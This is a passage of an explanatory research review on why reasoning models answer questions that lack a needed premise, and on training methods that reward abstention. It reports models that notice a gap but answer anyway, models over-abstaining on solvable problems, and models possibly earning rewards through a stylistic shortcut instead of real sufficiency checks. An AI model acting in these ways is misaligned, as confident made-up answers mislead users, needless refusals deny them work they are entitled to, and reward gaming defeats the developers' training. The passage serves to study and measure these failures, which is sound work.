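When one answerable and one unanswerable question are picked at random, the difference is larger for the answerable one about 81% of the time. But the model still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. It had some information about which questions to decline, but often not enough to change the reply.

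Because the final scores are sums, the researchers could trace the difference to individual components of the network. They attached an adjustable gate to each of the most promising components and trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. During this training, they also pushed every gate open in one run and closed in another. Components whose gates resisted the push made up the "circuit", typically about 5% of the network. Nguyen and colleagues describe a pattern in which components that favour answering act in earlier layers and those that favour abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the decision.

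The evidence for these two roles is mixed. Tripling the output of the "abstaining" components reduced wrong answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, as expected, although the models also declined more answerable questions. But switching off the "answering" components changed 32% of all decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3% the other way, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these components push towards an answer. The labels are also confusing, because the paper's worked example classes a component as "abstaining" even though it favours answering on every question, and does so more strongly on unanswerable ones.

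A separate classifier using the circuit's activity chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own first-word preference. This supports the more modest claim that the network contains useful information its replies don't reflect.

One of the three question sets resembles a clue-deletion test. Its questions require several documents, and the unanswerable versions lack one of them. On an average of the published rates, the models leaned towards answering only 10% of these unanswerable versions, compared with 33% and 39% of the unanswerable questions in the other two sets. However, they also leaned towards abstaining on 42% of the answerable questions in this set, so much of the apparent success may be general caution.

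The method also probably can't explain most failures on grid puzzles, because it examines the model before the model writes anything. At that point, a model can estimate whether a question looks answerable, but it usually has to work through the clues to determine whether they allow a second solution.

### Recalling the original puzzle

A model that remembers a published puzzle may repeat the original answer, and checking that answer against the remaining clues will reveal nothing wrong.

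The ZebraLogic puzzles are public, so Hou and Tang checked whether their models favoured the original solutions. In 119 cases, two models had the same most frequent solution. It was the original in 39 of them (33%), compared with about 42% expected by chance. When they shuffled the order of the clues and values, each model gave the original solution almost exactly as often as their search-order predictions implied, with an uncertainty of about 5 or 6 percentage points either way. These results show no sign that recall drove the answers. They provide little evidence about famous puzzles or much larger models, and memory could still explain Gemini's olympiad scores.

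A model can also recall a familiar type of problem without recalling its answer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap* describes a question that asks for the probability that three points are all closer to each other than the radius of a circle, but doesn't state how the points are chosen or how to measure the distances. A model without the extra training assumed the usual contest version, with points placed at random on the circle, and calculated an answer. The researchers note that its word choices showed little uncertainty as it filled in these conditions, and suggest that it had seen many similar problems. This is only one example, but the same could happen with a logic puzzle if a model supplies a usual clue without noticing that the text omits it.

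### Missing the second solution

A model might try to check for other solutions and fail. The failure would then come from the puzzle's difficulty, and a better solver should abstain more often. Ouyang's café problems give this explanation some support, since GPT-4o missed more gaps when they were several steps from the question.

Hou and Tang's results give only indirect evidence about how far models search. They cut a model's written reasoning short at nine points and had the model continue 16 times from each. For a typical problem, the share of continuations that ended in the original reply's solution first reached 90% after 40 to 80% of the reasoning, depending on the model and the number of solutions. The share often rose sharply when the model first tried out a placement, with a phrase such as "Suppose E4 = V2". So the models hadn't fixed their answer at the start, but the results don't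 show whether they spent the remaining reasoning looking for alternatives or just finishing the first solution.

In another experiment, the models had to list every solution and then choose one at random. Almost all of gpt-oss-20b's replies remained valid, but Olmo-3.1-32B's share of valid replies fell by 20 percentage points. Some models may be unable to complete a full search even on small problems, although the drop could also reflect badly formatted final answers, which would count as invalid.

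A model that can't find a second solution is easy to confuse with one that never looks for it. If the model finds that solution after an added clue points to it, this doesn't show which was the case, because the clue narrows the search.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different result if the tester changes the puzzle or the request. In the table, a model was given the three-house puzzle without clue 3 and answered "Cara" to "Who owns the dog?" The table also assumes that the complete puzzle is well known, so the model could be recalling its answer.

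| Explanation | Change to the test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model stops at the first solution | List the names as Cara, Ben, Ann instead of Ann, Ben, Cara | The answer changes to Ben |
| The model notices the gap but answers | Read the reasoning, then repeat the question with permission to abstain | The reasoning mentions that Ben could own the dog, and the model abstains when allowed |
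| The model recalls the original | Replace clue 3 with "Cara lives immediately to the left of Ben" | The model still names Cara, although the answer is now Ben |
| The model can't find the second solution | Show it the first arrangement and ask for a different one, or a proof that there is none | It wrongly claims that there is none |

Reversing the list of names should change the answer if the model fills the houses from left to right and takes the names in the order listed. Ann must be in house 1. With the usual list, Ben goes in house 2 and Cara gets house 3 and the dog. With the reversed list, Cara goes in house 2, so Ben gets house 3 and the dog. A model that relies on memory should name Cara as the dog's owner both times. A single changed answer could be chance, so the tester needs many puzzles and several runs of each version.

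The recall test also needs a control, because a model that names Cara after the clue is replaced may have made an ordinary mistake. The tester should therefore give it new puzzles of the same size. If the model handles replaced clues well in new puzzles but keeps giving the published answers to old ones, recall is the likely reason.

Asking for a different arrangement helps to distinguish the first and last rows. A model that normally stops early should find the other arrangement once asked, while one that can't search well enough should fail. The tester should include complete puzzles, where the correct reply is that there is no other arrangement, because otherwise the request reveals that another one exists.

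More than one explanation can apply to the same model. It might repeat a memorized answer to a famous puzzle, stop reasoning early on a new one, and detect the gap but answer anyway when the missing fact is obvious. Testers should therefore report how many guesses fit each explanation.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

A common way to check a model's answer is to ask several times and trust an answer that stays the same. This can catch random mistakes, but it is a poor test of whether the clues settle the question. If a puzzle has two solutions and a model gives one 85% of the time and the other 15%, three separate replies will all give the same solution about 62% of the time. They may agree even more often on the answer to the question, because different solutions can lead to the same answer.

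Nguyen and colleagues included a method of this kind in their comparison, which generates ten replies, groups those that mean the same thing, and treats a wide spread of meanings as a sign that the model should abstain. Its score for separating answerable from unanswerable questions averaged 0.53 across the ten models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Agreement within a single piece of reasoning can also mislead. Liu and colleagues tested a method that stops the reasoning once the same interim answer appears three times in a row. Abstentions rose, partly because fewer replies reached the length limit, but the models also made up answers more often than without the method. Asking again in the same conversation is no more reliable. When Hou and Tang left an earlier answer in the conversation, Olmo-3.1-32B became more likely to repeat it, by 15 percentage points if it was the model's preferred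 answer and by 33 points if it was an alternative.

Asking a second model is not an independent check either. Pairs of Hou and Tang's three main models had the same most frequent solution on 66 to 77% of the ZebraLogic puzzles, compared with about 39% if one model in each pair had chosen evenly among the solutions. Two models that tend to search in similar orders will often reach the same solution first, even when the puzzle has others.

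Disagreement is much more informative. Two valid arrangements with different answers prove that the question is undetermined, even if 99 other replies agree.

Testers can make such disagreements more likely by shuffling the order of the values and clues before each run. On symbolic problems with six solutions, shuffling the values and facts increased the variety of Qwen3-1.7B's valid replies from the equivalent of about 2.5 equally common solutions to 4.6. Asking the models to choose a solution at random hardly changed the variety on the symbolic problems. Shuffling also increased the variety on ZebraLogic, but each model still favoured its usual solution more than Hou and Tang had predicted, so testers still need to use a solver to check matching answers from shuffled prompts.

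## Training models to notice the gap

Models probably learn during training to answer even when they recognise that information is missing. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. The model writes several replies to each problem, and a program checks each final answer against the known one. In the simplest scheme, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. Training then makes replies with above-average rewards more likely.

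Under this reward, "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) points out that guessing is therefore never worse than abstaining. For example, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while abstaining earns 0. The training problems also all have answers, so the model never sees a case where it should abstain.

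Mohamadi and colleagues changed the reward so that a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −λ, and abstaining scores 0. A guess with probability p of being right then scores p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 50% for λ = 1 and 91% for λ = 10. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some characters always lie and the rest always tell the truth. With λ = 1, wrong answers fell from about 15% to under 2%, and the model abstained on about 60% of the harder puzzles and 10% of the easier ones. With λ = 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

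All of those puzzles were solvable. The model learned to decline puzzles it found hard, which would count as over-abstention in a deletion test. To learn to notice missing clues, a model probably needs training problems where abstaining is correct.

### Mixing in problems without an answer

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on about 40,000 competition problems. They followed each problem with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Even so, answer-only training made the models refuse less often. On Sun and colleagues' unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%.

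The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with versions that o3-mini had made unanswerable, and gave a reward of 1 for refusing those. The table compares the two kinds of training by refusals on Sun and colleagues' unanswerable problems and accuracy on GSM8K, the standard set of school math problems.

| Model | Refusals, answer-only | Refusals, 10% unanswerable | Accuracy, answer-only | Accuracy, 10% unanswerable |
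|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 83% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 80% | 80% |

The smallest model learned to refuse only when unanswerable problems made up 30% of the training.

Accuracy on solvable problems fell more when unanswerable problems made up a larger share of the training. Qwen2.5-7B's average fell from about 55% with no unanswerable problems to 45% when they made up half. The reward helps to explain why. Refusing a solvable problem earned 0, the same as getting it wrong. If 10% of problems are unanswerable and a model can't tell which, refusing earns it 0.1 on average, while answering earns 0.9 times its chance of solving a solvable problem. Refusing is then better when that chance is below 11%. At a 30% share the threshold rises to 43%, and at 50% refusing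 is never worse than answering.

Two of the researchers checked a random sample of the problems o3-mini had altered and judged 87% of the alterations correct, so about one in eight may have trained models to respond incorrectly.

### Rewarding more than a refusal

ACA-RL, the training method in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, rewards requests for the missing premise and conditional answers more highly than plain abstention. About 30% of its training problems lack a premise. The researchers compared it with answer-only training and with training that rewards only "I don't know" on those problems. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with the score on the paper's own benchmark beside three sets of ordinary mathematics problems:

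| Training | Behaviour score | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.81 | 83.69 | 75.20 | 37.08 |
| Answer-only | 8.66 | 93.85 | 93.40 | 64.58 |
| "I don't know" | 48.72 | 88.02 | 92.40 | 63.33 |
| ACA-RL | 51.73 | 91.50 | 92.60 | 64.16 |

(The model in the first row had already had supervised training on the researchers' synthetic data, so it is not an untouched Qwen3-8B.)

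Answer-only training greatly improved the model's mathematics but cut its behaviour score by more than half. Both kinds of training with missing premises reversed that drop and kept most of the mathematical gain. ACA-RL lost less on the school problems than "I don't know" training did. The AIME differences are too small to matter. The set has 30 problems and the model tried each eight times, so the gap between answer-only training and ACA-RL is one answer out of 240.

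Abstaining every time would score 50, so 51.73 is less impressive than it looks next to 8.66. The three-point lead over "I don't know" training is also small for a benchmark of 274 problems. However, ACA-RL led on all three models tested, by nearly eight points on Qwen3-14B. Abstentions appeared early in training, and conditional answers and requests gradually replaced some of them.

Answer-only training barely changed how often the model abstained when the prompt invited "I don't know". It abstained on 74% of Sun and colleagues' unanswerable problems, compared with 73% before reinforcement learning. The training seems to have removed this model's habit of volunteering that something is missing, but not its ability to notice it. Shi and colleagues' models stopped refusing even with the same invitation. Some of the difference may be because those models were older and only the exact phrase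 counted as a refusal.

The researchers also varied the share of missing-premise problems in shorter runs on 10,000 problems:

| Share of missing-premise problems | Behaviour score | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.28 | 92.49 | 63.33 |
| 30% | 43.79 | 90.14 | 60.83 |
| 50% | 53.19 | 82.10 | 52.56 |

Going from 10% to 30% raised the behaviour score by about 15 points and lowered mathematics scores by two or three points. Going from 30% to 50% raised the behaviour score by another nine points but lowered the score on each mathematics set by eight.

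### Stopping once the gap appears

Tsvilodub and colleagues started from a different symptom. People in their experiment spent no longer on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, whereas reasoning models typically mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning and then kept going. Their SURE reward penalises the part that follows:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

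Accuracy is 1 if the model correctly answers a solvable question or abstains on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. The reasoning has n sentences, and sentence k is the first in which a judging model finds a statement that information is missing. Suppose a model mentions the gap in sentence 5 of 20 and then abstains at the end. Three quarters of its reasoning comes after sentence 5, so it earns 0.625. If it had stopped at sentence 6, it would have earned about 0.92. If no sentence mentions a gap, the last term is zero, so a correct answer earns 1 and a guess at an unanswerable question earns 0.5.

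On solvable problems, the reward formula could discourage a model from raising a doubt and then resolving it. A careful solver might write early on that the price of an egg isn't given, then deduce it and answer correctly. That reply could earn little more than 0.5, about the same as a wrong answer that raises no doubts.

The researchers trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion on a set of questions, 60% of which were unanswerable. Abstention rose by an average of 14.7% according to the paper's abstract, but by 17.5 percentage points according to its results section. Reasoning became 44% shorter on average, and accuracy on solvable questions fell by 3 points, compared with 9 points under a simple length penalty.

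Most of the abstention gain seems to come from the unanswerable questions in the training data, not from the penalty. When the researchers rewarded accuracy alone on the same data, three of the four models abstained at least as often as they did with SURE on school problems with a number removed. The penalty most clearly shortened the reasoning. For unanswerable questions, average reasoning fell from 1,261 tokens to 591 with SURE, but only to 1,170 with the accuracy reward.

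*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* trains a model to decide whether a question is answerable before it starts solving, and to abstain if it isn't. Abstention on underspecified questions rose from 18.6% to 88.5% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and from 21.1% to 72.4% for Qwen3-30B. Simpler reinforcement learning with missing-premise problems reached 52.7% and 63.6%. The early decision also led the two models to decline 7.6% and 5.3% of well-defined questions, all of which they had answered before training.

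An early verdict suits the question about a dog's prednisone better than a grid puzzle, where the gap usually appears only during the deduction.

### Puzzles with no solution

*Learning the Boundary of Solvability* trains a model on puzzles as well as contest mathematics. The puzzles involve making 24 from a few numbers, shading a grid of digits (Hitori), escaping from mazes, and finding routes that visit every point of a network once. Solvers confirm which puzzles are solvable. "Unsolvable" means no solution exists, so the training covers contradictions and blocked routes but not puzzles with too many solutions.

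The reward distinguishes between saying that a problem is unsolvable and saying that it is beyond the model's capabilities, a distinction testers also need to make. Calling a problem unsolvable earns 1 if that is true and −0.5 if it is false. The reward for the other reply is positive only when the model's success rate on that problem is below a target.

After training, Qwen3-4B recognised 87.5% of unsolvable problems, up from 38.8%, and solved 69.4% of the solvable ones, up from 43.4%. The penalty worked only when the training data included unsolvable examples. Without them, a model can avoid the penalty by never calling a problem unsolvable, and Qwen3-1.7B's detection rate was 4.2% with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

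Training on solvable problems alone lowered detection from 34.6% to 4.1% in a Llama model but raised it from 38.8% to 62.6% in Qwen3-4B. The rise may have occurred because a better solver can try all the possibilities and find that none works. That skill wouldn't reveal a missing clue, because the model would still find a solution. Some of the training may even reinforce the habit of stopping at the first solution, since any expression that equals 24 is a correct answer to the number puzzle.

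### Sufficiency or style?

A model could earn these rewards without checking whether a problem has enough information. In ACA-RL's training data, a language model rewrote every missing-premise problem, while the solvable problems came straight from the original collection. Shi and colleagues also had o3-mini rewrite only the unanswerable problems. So smooth, slightly vague wording was a clue to the right reply. Rewriting the solvable problems with the same model would remove much of that clue.

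The shortcut is hard to detect with the ACA-RL benchmark because its problems came from the same generator as the training data, though in a different batch, and its five reply categories also set the reward. A GPT-based judge assigned the categories in both training and evaluation. The researchers acknowledge the shared rubric and recommend independent scoring.

Results on problems from other research groups suggest that the models learned more than the style of one problem generator. ACA-RL scored almost the same on Sun and colleagues' altered problems as on its own benchmark. Training on Shi and colleagues' problems gave a score of 47.35 on the ACA-RL benchmark, only four points below training on the researchers' own data.

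Training on problems made in the style of Ouyang's café prices gave just 15.41. Of the three sources, these problems are the closest to clue deletion, but they also have the most uniform wording, so a model may learn only to recognize deletions in that template. None of these studies trained a model on varied problems and then tested it on precise deletions.

Asking a model to explain what is missing gives better evidence that it noticed the gap, because recognising an altered problem by its wording wouldn't be enough to produce the explanation. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) gave a model a reward of 0.3 for saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable question and another 0.7 if its explanation matched a reference. Their model, built on Qwen2.5-3B, abstained on 68.1% of the unanswerable questions in their main test, up from 9.4%, and gave the right explanation on 55.1%, up from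 0.6%. But most of that test came from the same datasets and pipeline as the supervised training examples.

On Abstain-QA, which was not used in training, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, while needless abstention rose only from 15.3% to 16.8%. The skill therefore transferred, but the gain was about 10 points, compared with 59 on data like the training data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier research in which abstention learned through instruction tuning also transferred poorly across subjects. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) reports only "hints of generalization" when a model trained on mathematics was tested on AbstentionBench's wider range of subjects.

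Some apparent transfer is impossible to interpret. Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics, and it then refused 99% of the unanswerable questions from Quora and similar sites. The researchers conclude that it learned to reason about the limits of its knowledge. But the test contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%.

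The only transfer result on grid puzzles has a similar weakness. After the training in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Qwen3-4B detected 87.0% of unsolvable zebra puzzles, a type it wasn't trained on, up from 69.0%. But it solved only 8.8% of the solvable ones. The paper doesn't break down these failures, which could include many solvable puzzles that the model called unsolvable. DeepSeek-V3.2 detected 91.0% and solved 94.5%, which is much harder to explain by a general tendency to call puzzles unsolvable.

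### The cost on solvable problems

How much the training increases needless abstention depends heavily on the baseline. Liang and colleagues describe a modest increase, from 18.8% in the original model to 20.4% after training, but the original model was also poor at answering. When they repeated the training without unanswerable problems, the model abstained needlessly on only 0.5% of solvable questions and answered 67.5% correctly. By that comparison, including unanswerable problems lowered accuracy by about ten points, to 57.2%.

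The reward subtracted 1 point for abstaining on a solvable question. Without that penalty, needless abstention reached 36.2% and accuracy fell to 46.1%. Even with it, one solvable question in five went unanswered.

Tsvilodub and colleagues report an over-abstention rate of 18.4% for Qwen3-4B after SURE training, well below the 33.3% for a method that interrupts the reasoning when a probe detects a gap. They don't give the rate before training, so the increase is unknown. More worryingly, three of the four models answered 92 to 95% of solvable school problems correctly partway through SURE training, but only 72 to 76% by the end. Over the same period, abstention on the unanswerable versions rose by about five points in two of these models and fell by four in the third. The drop in correct answers is hard to reconcile with the average accuracy loss of 3 points, and the paper doesn't explain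 it.

Accuracy alone can't show whether a model has become too cautious. ACA-RL matched answer-only training on LiveBench, a broad test of ordinary problems, but scored lower on the science problems in SciBench (53.7 against 56.0). Neither score distinguishes a needless question from a wrong answer. In an extreme case, from one setting of *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, an ordinary training method made Qwen3-1.7B-Base abstain on every training problem. The paper's own method avoided this and ended with 21% of problems solved and 58% declined.

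### A held-out deletion test

Clue deletion could distinguish between these possibilities if the puzzles come from a generator and a format that the training never used. A program should write every version from the same sentence templates, so that models can't use style to tell which ones lack an answer. The most useful items pair two deletions with two questions. In the three-house puzzle, for example, deleting clue 3 leaves the dog's owner undetermined but not the fish's, and deleting clue 4 does the reverse.

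A model that reacts only to the clues, or only to the question, can choose correctly between answering and abstaining in at most two of the four cases. A model that abstains at random half the time gets all four right no more than once in 16 sets, on average. A solver can find many sets like this in larger puzzles.

The tester should compare three models built from the same starting point: one with no further training, one with answer-only training, and one trained for the same length of time with missing-premise problems mixed in. All three should be able to solve the complete puzzles. The tester should give each model the plain question and, separately, a version that permits abstention and is worded differently from the training prompt. A solver, rather than the judge used in training, should score the responses by checking the owners named and any fact requested.

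The comparison with the answer-only model then indicates what the extra training taught:

| What the model learned | Settled questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| To check sufficiency | Still answers correctly | Abstains far more often and can name a fact that would settle the answer |
| To recognise the style of altered problems | Little change | Little change |
| To be cautious in general | Abstains more often | Abstains more often, by a similar amount |

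A mixed result is likely, and the number of sets of four that a model gets entirely right would show how much of the gain comes from checking whether the clues are sufficient. The tester should then repeat the test with a second format, such as the café prices. A model that improves on both has probably learned to check whether a problem gives enough information, while one that improves only on grid puzzles may have learned a method specific to grids.
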